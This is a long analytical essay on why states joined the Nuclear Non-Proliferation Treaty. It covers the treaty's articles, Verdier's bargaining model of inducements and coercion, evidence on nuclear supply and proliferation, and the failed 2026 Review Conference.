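# Why States Joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Inducements, Coercion and What an AI Agreement Could Use

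## The treaty's terms and what it means to join

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The five members that had nuclear weapons before 1967 promise to negotiate on disarmament, but they have no deadline for giving up their arsenals. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, and nearly every state now belongs to it. Scholars disagree about why so many governments accepted such unequal terms. They dispute what happened in particular countries, but much of the disagreement arises because they use the word "join" loosely and because rewards are hard to tell from threats.

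### What the articles require

The treaty is short enough that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints all eleven articles on two pages.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains that the states still outside the treaty could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require India, Israel and Pakistan to give up their arsenals.

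Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage non-nuclear-weapon states to make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, build or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in building them. The treaty does not forbid states to make the material used in these weapons, so long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can check.

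Article III sets up those checks. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with special regard for developing countries, but it names no quantities, prices or dates. Article VI is just as vague. It commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that the treaty has no provision for verifying these disarmament commitments.

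Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it judges for itself whether they qualify. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Iranian politicians are now discussing the same step, after Israel and the United States attacked the country in February 2026. In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that the government had not decided and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to IANS's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026). By mid-November members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*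 (2026). On 23 November the chairman of the parliament's security committee said it was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership approved, according to *Fars* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties had to extend it either for fixed periods or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A government that ratified in the 1970s therefore accepted obligations with an exit clause and no settled duration after 1995, a smaller commitment than members have today.

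### Safeguards, enrichment and reprocessing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states, but not nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins late must open talks with the IAEA by the day it deposits its ratification, and the resulting agreement must enter into force within eighteen months. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, member or not, unless safeguards cover the material.

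The inspectors concentrate on two kinds of plant, one of which enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, but weapon designers want over 90 per cent. The introductory guide by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies assumes that a weapon needs 10 to 25 kilograms of uranium at that level. Going from 0.7 to 13.5 per cent takes about as much effort, for a given amount of final product, as going from 13.5 to 90, so a country that enriches for peaceful reasons has already done part of the work of making weapons material.

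The other route uses plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, captures neutrons. A chemical process called reprocessing then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. A simple device needs 5 to 8 kilograms. An operator who wants good weapon material removes the fuel after two to six months, sooner than one who wants cheap electricity. Inspectors need to see the fuel because much of the difference between a civilian and a military reactor programme is how long the fuel stays in the reactor.

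### Signing, ratifying, accepting safeguards, stopping

When people write that a state "joined the NPT", they may mean that it signed the treaty, ratified it, let inspectors in, or stopped trying to build a bomb. These events can happen decades apart and in almost any order.

Signing the treaty does not make its terms legally binding on a state. That happens when the state ratifies, or accedes if it never signed, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Egypt signed on the first day, 1 July 1968, and ratified in February 1981. Kuwait ratified 21 years after signing. Among states that worried Washington, South Korea signed on the first day and ratified in April 1975, West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975, and Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976. Japan's reasons for signing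 may have little to do with its reasons for ratifying six years later under a different prime minister.

Somalia is the most extreme case of a state ratifying the treaty without accepting safeguards. It signed on the day the treaty opened for signature and ratified on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty entered into force. In April 2026 Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea still had no safeguards agreements with the IAEA, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. No one seriously suspects any of the three of wanting a bomb. All three have been in breach of the treaty's deadline for concluding an agreement for decades, but they still count as parties.

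For security, the gap that matters is between joining the treaty and stopping weapons work. Iraq ratified in October 1969, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War the outside world learned of a secret weapons programme that IAEA inspectors had failed to detect. Libya ratified in May 1975 but announced only in December 2003 that it would dismantle its weapons programme. Both ratification dates come from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six devices and dismantled them before acceding in July 1991, then admitted this two years later. France refused to sign in 1968 but announced that it would act exactly as the members did, and acceded only in 1992.

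Taiwan shows why the distinction matters for the dispute over motives. It signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. According to the Arms Control Association, American pressure ended a covert Taiwanese weapons programme in the 1980s. This is good evidence that pressure can stop weapons work, but it cannot be evidence that the same pressure made Taiwan ratify, because Taiwan had ratified more than a decade earlier.

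### Membership from 1968 to today

Fifty-nine countries signed when the treaty opened, by the count of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Entry into force required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty others. The treaty had 46 parties when that day came in March 1970, so it cleared the bar with three to spare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, in VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019), gives the later course:

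| End of year | Parties |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 97 |
| 1980 | 114 |
| 1985 | 133 |
| 1990 | 141 |

Some fifty more states followed, among them France, China, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine in the 1990s. Palestine was the last to join, in 2015. The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea is counted and 190 if it is not. The parties disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was lawful, and the United Nations still lists its 1985 accession. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have not joined.

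These totals count Kuwait and Japan equally. A shorter list is more useful for judging who was persuaded to give up something real. In February 1963 a secret US Department of Defense memorandum named eight countries as likely to be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only Canada and Sweden were among the 46 parties when the treaty entered into force. Italy and West Germany ratified in May 1975 and Japan a year later. China joined as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992, and India and Israel never joined.

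### Two explanations

One account of why states joined treats the treaty as a grand bargain. The non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, and the assurance that their neighbours were forgoing nuclear weapons too. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, emphasises the link between non-proliferation and civilian cooperation, and argues that the treaty has lasted largely because it kept obligations and benefits in balance. The drafting history gives this account some support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the negotiators revised the draft to meet the concerns of countries without nuclear weapons, including their wish for the eventual elimination of the arsenals, which suggests that those countries valued the concessions. The account also fits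 the recurring complaints about slow disarmament at the treaty's periodic conferences, which suggest that the states complaining believe disarmament was part of the deal.

The other account starts from the fact that the two superpowers wrote the text. The United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before the international disarmament committee on 24 August 1967. In this account, Articles IV and VI were too vague to persuade a government that had a dangerous neighbour and the means to build a bomb, and such governments joined because of the inducements and threats the superpowers directed at them individually. The political scientist Daniel Verdier (2008) writes in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers "bribed and threatened some of their respective clients" into signing. A client is a state that depends on a stronger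 one, its patron, for a security guarantee, a commitment to defend it, in some cases with nuclear weapons. The order in which ratifications were sought fits this account. The first efforts focused on American allies, above all West Germany and Japan, and later ones on the non-aligned countries of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, according to VCDNP.

This second account is usually called "coercion," which is slightly unfair because it also involves bribes. Its defenders all believe that the decisive offers were made outside the treaty.

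Verdier does not choose between the two accounts. He sorts states by their cost of compliance, meaning what a state loses by giving up the weapons option, which is high for a state facing a dangerous rival. Where the cost was low, as in Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco, the treaty alone was enough, and he thinks some countries would have settled for much less than it offered. Where the cost was moderate, the superpowers had to add guarantees or threats tailored to each country. Where it was high, nothing worked for decades, and in some cases nothing ever did. If he is right, the grand bargain describes most of the members and the second account describes most of the members that could have built a bomb, so the two sides have partly been arguing about different countries.

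### Reward or threat: the baseline problem

An inducement is a benefit that a state would not otherwise receive. Coercion is a threat to harm the state or take away something it already has. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the offer or threat, and that baseline is often unknown.

The standard illustration is South Korea, which had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States blocked the sale, according to Verdier, by threatening to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction and by promising to keep its troops in the country. The threat over the reactor was clearly coercion, since the deliveries were already under way. The promise about the troops was an inducement if they would otherwise have left, but an implicit threat to remove them if they would otherwise have stayed.

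A client's choice alone cannot show whether it was coerced. If the troops are worth 10 to the client, and they stay if it complies and leave if it refuses, then complying is better than refusing by 10, whatever the client expected beforehand. A client that expected to lose the troops sees a gain of 10 for complying and no loss for refusing. A client that took them for granted sees no gain for complying and a loss of 10 for refusing. One that thought the odds were even sees a gain of 5 for complying and a loss of 5 for refusing. On this simple reckoning, all three have the same incentive and make the same choice.

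Evidence of expectations can show this, such as troop plans, budget debates and what the client's leaders told each other before the offer came. Even then, there may be two answers. Officials in Washington who had a withdrawal plan could honestly regard an offer to keep troops in place as a favour, while a president in Seoul who had never heard of the plan could just as honestly take it as a threat.

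The same problem applies to the treaty's own benefits. CAPSS counts access to civilian nuclear technology as something members gain, while Verdier lists the threat to deny outsiders nuclear material and technology as a stick. The threat was weak at first, because a state that stayed out could still buy what it needed by accepting safeguards on the particular plant. The United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, then began to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and the advantage of staying out disappeared. After that change, membership offered a country with no reactor access to nuclear technology, while a country that had long relied on a supplier to fuel its reactor had to join or run short of fuel.

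## How rewards and penalties substitute for each other

Verdier's 2008 article contains a mathematical model, simple enough to work through by hand, that treats rewards and threats as the same kind of quantity, so that more of one allows less of the other. The model explains why the superpowers surrounded a single treaty with so many private arrangements, and why the states they pressed hardest to join might be the hardest to keep in compliance.

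### The price of joining and the price of honesty

Verdier starts with two neighbouring rivals, each of which can build nuclear weapons or abstain. Building them costs c, and the intensity of the rivalry is z. If only one state builds, it gains z in influence and its neighbour loses z, so the first gets z − c and the second gets −z. If both build, the changes in influence cancel out and each gets −c. If both abstain, each gets 0.

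If z is 10 and c is 4, a state gains 6 by building, moving from 0 to 6 if its neighbour does not build and from −10 to −4 if its neighbour does. So both states build and get −4, though each would get 0 if neither built, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The superpowers, which Verdier treats as one actor, then make each state a three-part offer. A state that joins and disarms gets a reward, a. A state that stays out faces a penalty, d. A member caught cheating loses its reward and faces a separate penalty, s. Cheating goes undetected with probability q.

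A state that joins and complies gives up z − c and collects a. A state that stays out keeps z − c and suffers d. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying out when

a ≥ z − c − d.

A member that cheats also keeps z − c. It collects the reward if it escapes detection and suffers s if it does not, so complying is at least as good as cheating when

a ≥ (z − c) + qa − (1 − q)s.

The superpowers have no reason to overpay, so they set both conditions at equality. The condition on cheating then becomes a + s = (z − c)/(1 − q). The left side is everything a cheat loses if caught, the forfeited reward plus the penalty. Putting z − c − d in place of a gives the penalty for cheating:

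s = (z − c)q/(1 − q) + d.

With z = 10, c = 4 and an even chance of detection (q = 0.5), a caught cheat has to lose 12 in total. The superpowers can make up that 12 in different ways:

| Penalty for staying out (d) | Reward for joining (a) | Penalty for cheating (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 |

Rewards and penalties are substitutes because each extra unit of pressure on outsiders reduces the reward needed to get them to join by one unit. But it also raises the penalty needed to deter cheating by one unit. A state that joined for a reward of 6 has 6 to lose by cheating, even before anyone punishes it. If it had instead joined for a reward of 1 and to escape a penalty of 5, it would have only 1 to lose, so deterring it from cheating would depend almost entirely on fear of punishment.

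Verdier explains the same result differently, arguing that pressure brings in harder cases. If the superpowers keep the reward at 6 and raise the penalty for staying out from 0 to 5, states with a rivalry of up to 15 will join, instead of up to 10. Deterring the state at 15 from cheating takes a penalty of 16.

Detection matters even more than pressure. If inspectors miss nine cheats in ten, a state caught cheating has to lose 60. With no outside pressure, the penalty for cheating then rises from 6 to 54. Cheating is also hard to detect. Since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

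### Why the model cannot say which lever worked

The row of the table that the superpowers would choose depends on the resources their threats require. Verdier assumes that even a threat nobody carries out requires resources, because a superpower has to build a reputation for following through. Without that assumption, a superpower could make any threat without using resources, and every state would comply.

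Suppose each unit of either threat costs the superpowers 0.5 and each unit of reward costs 1. Then every row of the table costs them 9. If threats cost 0.4 a unit, the bottom row costs least, and they would offer no reward. If threats cost 0.6, the top row costs least, and they would not threaten outsiders. A combination of the reward and both threats is an equilibrium only when one unit of each threat together costs the same as one unit of reward, and then every combination is equally good.

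Verdier concedes that this is a knife-edge condition. He focuses on it because the actual treaty combines a reward with both penalties, and he suggests that the even balance may reflect the unsettled argument over whether rewards or penalties work better. He then takes d as given and solves for the other two.

This limits what the model can contribute to the dispute over motives. In every row the state joins and complies, at the same cost to the superpowers, so nobody can tell from its joining which row it was in.

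The rows do differ for the state itself, which ends with 6 if the superpowers rely on rewards and with 1 if they threaten it with a penalty of 5. But 1 is better than the −4 it would get in an arms race, because its neighbour has disarmed too. A government could join under threat and still be glad that the treaty existed, so a member's later satisfaction is poor evidence that nobody coerced it.

### One treaty and many private deals

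A treaty offers every state the same terms, so it must give out more than private deals would when states need different rewards to join. Suppose five states need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A treaty that all five will join must give each of them 5, for a total of 25. Five private deals, each giving a state exactly what it needs, total 15. The difference of 10, which Verdier calls the agent surplus, goes to states that would have joined for less.

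Private deals have to be negotiated one by one. If every agreement costs T to negotiate, the treaty costs 25 + T and the five deals cost 15 + 5T, so the deals are cheaper when T is below 2.5.

That comparison leaves out what the superpowers did, which was to write a modest treaty and supplement it with private deals. At T = 2.5, the treaty alone and the five deals alone each cost 27.5, while a treaty that pays 3 plus private top-ups for the two neediest states costs 25.5. In this example, some mixture of the two is cheapest whenever T is between 1 and 4.

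The superpowers can also decide that a state is not worth the price. Suppose they value each state's abstention at 7. The state that needs 5 would cost 7.5 with the negotiation included, so they do better without it. The state that needs 4 costs 6.5, so they make the deal. The other three join on the treaty's terms alone. This produces the three groups in Verdier's classification:

- **Won over by the treaty alone.** Besides the six quick ratifiers such as Mexico and Senegal, Verdier's main case is Sweden. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no wish to, though that would depend on whether West Germany acquired them.
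- **In need of private deals.** Verdier places most of the two superpowers' allies here. He adds Egypt, which received American reassurances about Israel's intentions, and Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which received American mediation and money after the Soviet Union broke up.
- **Left out and penalised.** Verdier puts not only India, Israel and Pakistan here but also Brazil, Argentina, Chile, South Africa, Cuba and Algeria, which stayed out for decades before joining.

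Verdier's statistical test on ratification dates broadly supports this pattern, but some individual cases fit badly. He reports that some outsiders avoided penalties. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan, which lasted until 1990. South Africa also shows that the boundary between the groups is not sharp. Verdier credits American bilateral diplomacy with an important role in its denuclearisation, but elsewhere lists it among countries that joined in the 1990s with no incentives beyond those in the treaty or implied by it.

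### Credible threats

Verdier assumes that states believe the threats. For American sanctions, this is doubtful in the treaty's early years. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) dates their credibility to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and Washington began to use them regularly. West Germany, Italy and Japan had ratified by then, so any penalty that persuaded them to join probably took another form. According to the same article, sanctions since then have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. The deterrent effect is easy to miss because sanctions are not imposed when the threat of them works.

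A state must also believe that joining will spare it the penalty. Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that even severe and believable threats fail when the target expects to suffer whatever it does. To add this to Verdier's formula, let p be the probability, in the state's view, that it will suffer the outside penalty even after joining. Only (1 − p)d then counts as pressure. With d = 5 and p = 0.4, the reward the state needs rises from 1 to 3. With p = 1, the threat has no effect, however large it is.

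Pauly thinks South Africa was in roughly this position in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders believed that nuclear concessions would not bring relief from economic sanctions, because their critics also wanted an end to apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions.

Kaplow (2015) points out that punishment can be uneven and sporadic even in institutions with formal enforcement rules. If only half of the cheats that inspectors catch are punished, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter as well, 22 instead of 11 in the row where d is 5.

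### Complete information

Private deals depend on the model's assumption that everybody knows every state's z and c. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, a later and more general version of the theory, ask what happens if the founders of an agreement know the range of costs but not each state's cost. Every state then claims the highest cost the founders would be willing to cover. In the example above, all five would ask for 5. Private deals would cost 25 plus the cost of five negotiations, while a treaty would cost 25 plus the cost of one. The founders would do better to offer uniform terms than private deals.

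States did bargain in this way. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence finding that, to win concessions, several allies had played up the risk that they would build a bomb. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea sought more military assistance and firmer defence commitments, and Japan sought the return of Okinawa. Yet the superpowers went on making private deals. Either they knew enough about their clients to discount the bluffing, or they gave some of them too much. If they gave too much, the size of a concession is a poor guide to what the client needed.

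A state can also gain by waiting, which is impossible in Verdier's model because the superpowers make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bas and Coe argue that deals are most likely either early, when a weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when outsiders believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, even though it is backed by a threat of immediate conflict and the early one only by a threat of sanctions. A state that expects the late offer will refuse the early one. Verdier's formulas reproduce part of this if c stands for the programme's remaining cost. If c falls from 4 to 1 as the programme advances and d stays at 5, the necessary reward and the penalty for cheating rise together, from 1 to 4 and from 11 to 14 respectively.

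### Superpowers acting as one

Verdier does not explain why two rivals would behave as a single actor. Coe and Vaynman argue that the rivals colluded because they had seen early on how proliferation disrupted their own alliances. Collusion among nuclear suppliers also matters for the formula, because a state that can buy from someone else has little to fear from a boycott. Gheorghe (2019, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*) finds that fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs when suppliers form a cartel, and that competition between great powers makes a cartel harder to hold together.

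Suppose competition cuts the penalty for staying out from 5 to 2 while the reward stays at 1. The treaty then attracts states with a rivalry of up to 7, down from 10. Verdier describes a similar case, in which the countries that controlled most uranium supplies (the United States, Canada and Australia) split from European countries willing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. The suppliers' group then did not meet for thirteen years.

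### Rivalries in pairs

Each state in the model has exactly one rival. Verdier admits that this is a simplification, since Chile worries about both Brazil and Argentina. The model also makes building weapons worth z − c to a state whether or not its neighbour has them, so the reward a state needs to join doesn't depend on whether its neighbour joins. That is hard to reconcile with Erlander's remark about West Germany, or with Verdier's expectation that countries join in coordination with their neighbours.

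Kaplow (2014) argues that states also look beyond their neighbours, judging from a regime's overall record whether others are complying, and finds in data on violations of the non-proliferation regime that this record influences later compliance. If so, cheating by a distant country can make a state less willing to comply, even when nothing has changed between it and its rival.

The superpowers cannot always negotiate one state's deal separately from the rest. India demanded that the nuclear powers disarm in exchange for its signature. Verdier argues that meeting this demand would have weakened the security guarantees that kept other countries in the treaty, so winning over India would have risked losing several of them.

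## Reactors, disarmament and neighbours' restraint as reasons to join

India asked for disarmament, did not get it and stayed out. According to the grand-bargain account, most other governments joined for help with nuclear energy, a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm, or the knowledge that their neighbours had also pledged not to build nuclear weapons. Such a benefit explains why states joined only if members got it and outsiders did not.

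### Reactors for members and outsiders

Article IV sets up no fund or agency, so the help it promises comes through two channels that are older than the treaty.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for experts, training and equipment out of members' voluntary contributions. Much of it goes to cancer treatment, crop breeding and water surveys, and the sums are small. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria together received a little over $55 million between 1997 and 2007, or about $1.25 million a year each. It also found that some of the money went to states outside the NPT, including India, since a government has to belong to the IAEA to take part but not to the treaty.

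The other channel, bilateral supply agreements, matters more. Under such an agreement, one government lets its companies and laboratories sell reactors and fuel to another country or train its scientists. For years, states outside the treaty could sign these agreements too, accepting safeguards only on what they bought. Canada sold power reactors to India and Pakistan, West Germany sold one to Argentina and France sold two to South Africa, although none of the four buyers had joined. Spain built a nuclear power industry before it joined in 1987.

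An outsider therefore got much the same goods as a member and opened fewer buildings to inspectors. For a government that wanted both reactors and the option of building nuclear weapons, Article IV was almost a reason to stay out.

Verdier points to a further technical benefit. Article V promised members the peaceful by-products of nuclear explosions at production cost, with no charge for research. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with such explosions. No member ever received one, so any government that gave weight to the offer in 1968 was mistaken.

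### Whether supply spread the bomb

The treaty's main inducement, peaceful nuclear help, works against its purpose if that help makes weapons easier to build. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this on over 2,000 civilian nuclear assistance agreements between governments from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann adds short case studies of India and Pakistan and concludes that no assistance is proliferation-proof.

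Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar link for the IAEA's own programme, specifically for aid related to the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. Their result is not evidence that supplying a radiotherapy machine carries the same risk.

Both findings are open to doubt because a government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to collect cooperation agreements. Some of the agreements may therefore be a result of its ambition and not a cause of it. Fuhrmann's result on security threats doesn't settle this, since a threatened government has more reason to seek both the help and the weapon.

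Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than others to pursue weapons. Among countries that pursued weapons, those with an energy programme were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors bring skills and plutonium, and that they give a government an excuse to buy enrichment or reprocessing plants. He argues that two political effects counteract this. A reactor programme attracts scrutiny from intelligence agencies, because it involves regular purchases from foreign firms, visible sites and known scientists, and usually brings inspectors. It also gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

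The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they count different things. Iraq and Libya both received research reactors and sought weapons, but neither ever had a nuclear power station. Such cases support Fuhrmann, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. A small reactor and a few dozen trained physicists give a country some of the skills needed for a weapon without making its electricity supply depend on foreign fuel.

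In the earlier example from Verdier's model, a state with a rivalry of 10 and a building cost of 4 needs a reward of 6 to join when nobody penalises outsiders. Suppose a reactor deal is worth 3 to the state, but the training and equipment cut the cost of a bomb from 4 to 3. The state now needs a reward of 7, so a deal worth 3 brings it only 2 closer to joining. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the loss needed to deter cheating also rises, from 12 to 14. But if the reactors attract enough attention to raise the chance of detection from 50 to 60 per cent, that loss falls to 11.7, slightly less than before the deal. Fuhrmann's mechanism is the fall in cost and Miller's is mostly the rise in detection, and a fairly small change in either can determine whether the deal makes cheating easier or harder to deter.

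### How supply became a penalty after 1974

India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with no safeguards, only an Indian assurance of peaceful use. Canada suspended its supply agreements, and some did not resume for a decade. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 they had agreed on a list of exports to control.

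The United States went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made full-scope safeguards (safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities) a condition of American nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. Existing customers had about two years to comply. This removed most of the advantage of staying out of the treaty.

Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), uses this change to answer Fuhrmann. She argues that after 1974 most major suppliers helped only buyers that joined non-proliferation agreements, the NPT above all. From case studies of how governments decided, she concludes that offering technology was an effective way to persuade states to join, and that Indonesia, Japan and Egypt were among those that joined partly to get it from Western suppliers. Once a state had joined, any later attempt at a bomb carried more serious consequences.

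Egypt is the most instructive of the three. It held back ratification while Israel stayed out, and a few months after it finally ratified in 1981, the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. That timing supports Gibbons, although Egypt had also made peace with Israel in 1979. But Egypt did not get its reactors then, and work on its first nuclear power station began only in 2022, with Russia as the supplier. The hope of reactors may have been enough to persuade Egypt to ratify, and it stayed in the treaty through the forty years before construction began. It still has not accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

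"Most major suppliers" slightly overstates the position in the 1980s, because the Suppliers Group as a whole did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992. When Argentina ordered another power reactor around 1980, it chose a West German bid over a cheaper Canadian one. Canada demanded full-scope safeguards and West Germany did not, so Argentina in effect paid extra to stay outside the treaty. South Africa lost its American fuel, but it bought some in Europe and went on building both a power station and bombs. Supply restrictions inconvenienced both governments but did not make them join, and much else had changed by the time they did so in the 1990s.

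In 2008 the Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the full-scope requirement, which gave a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty the trade that members had disarmed to get. In 2004 President George W. Bush had asked the group to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not already have it, but the group did not reach consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration then tried to write similar limits into some of its bilateral agreements.

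The suppliers' motives help explain the unevenness. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a separate article by Fuhrmann on the same 2,000 agreements, found that governments gave nuclear help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening existing relationships, and found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation norms guided them. His data start in 1950, two decades before the treaty, so Gibbons could still be right about the later years. But if suppliers mostly gave reactors to their friends, other countries could not have counted on getting one as a reward for joining.

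Some statistical evidence supports technology as a motive. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation summarises a 2007 study by Way and Sasikumar, who used survival models, which estimate how soon an event happens, to explain when states joined. The study found that countries with energy needs were likely to sign and those facing security threats were unlikely to. The memo objects that this finding does not fit the history of several advanced nuclear states, that it depends heavily on including every state in the world, and that the study does not separate signature from ratification. If the finding does depend on including every state, the energy motive may apply to many countries that would never have built a bomb anyway.

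### The disarmament promise

The non-nuclear states asked for much more than they got in Article VI. In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India, Sweden and other non-aligned members of the disarmament committee wanted specific measures, including an end to nuclear tests and a halt in the production of bomb material. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one that would oblige the nuclear powers to negotiate a test ban, an end to weapons manufacture and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers kept the duty to negotiate but dropped the list. Sweden then got the words "at an early date" added.

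Even after these changes, a cautious government could not have put much value on the promise of disarmament, and the superpowers' behaviour soon justified that caution. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty entered into force and more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. Over the same years the number of parties rose from 46 to 133. If many governments had made their membership depend on disarmament, governments would have stopped joining and existing members would have started to leave.

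Large cuts to nuclear arsenals came after the Cold War, and dozens more countries joined the treaty in the 1990s. The end of the superpower rivalry brought about the cuts and also removed several countries' reasons for staying out, so the timing does not show that countries joined because of the cuts. Negotiated measures made less progress. States signed a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and they have not begun serious negotiations on bomb material. Verdier calls disarmament a sticking point at every review conference, which the parties hold every five years, and leaves the promise to disarm out of his model.

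Many officials nevertheless believe that progress on disarmament strengthens non-proliferation and that failure to disarm weakens it. One argument is that governments will consider the deal unfair, and do less to uphold their side, if they see the nuclear powers breaking theirs. Another is that the leading powers' large arsenals make the bomb look worth having as a mark of status. Sceptics answer that governments want nuclear weapons because of particular enemies, and that American and Russian cuts do not change those enemies. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concluded in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) that steps towards disarmament probably increase support for non-proliferation, but modestly, because other considerations usually matter more.

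The nuclear powers' disarmament record may modestly affect how much extra inspection members will accept, or how readily they help to punish a violator, while having little influence on whether they belong to the treaty. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol, but it has not tried to leave the treaty either.

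### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent Review Conference, the eleventh, ended in New York on 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to fail to agree on a document. The main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on keeping a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision. He then sought agreement on procedural changes alone, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

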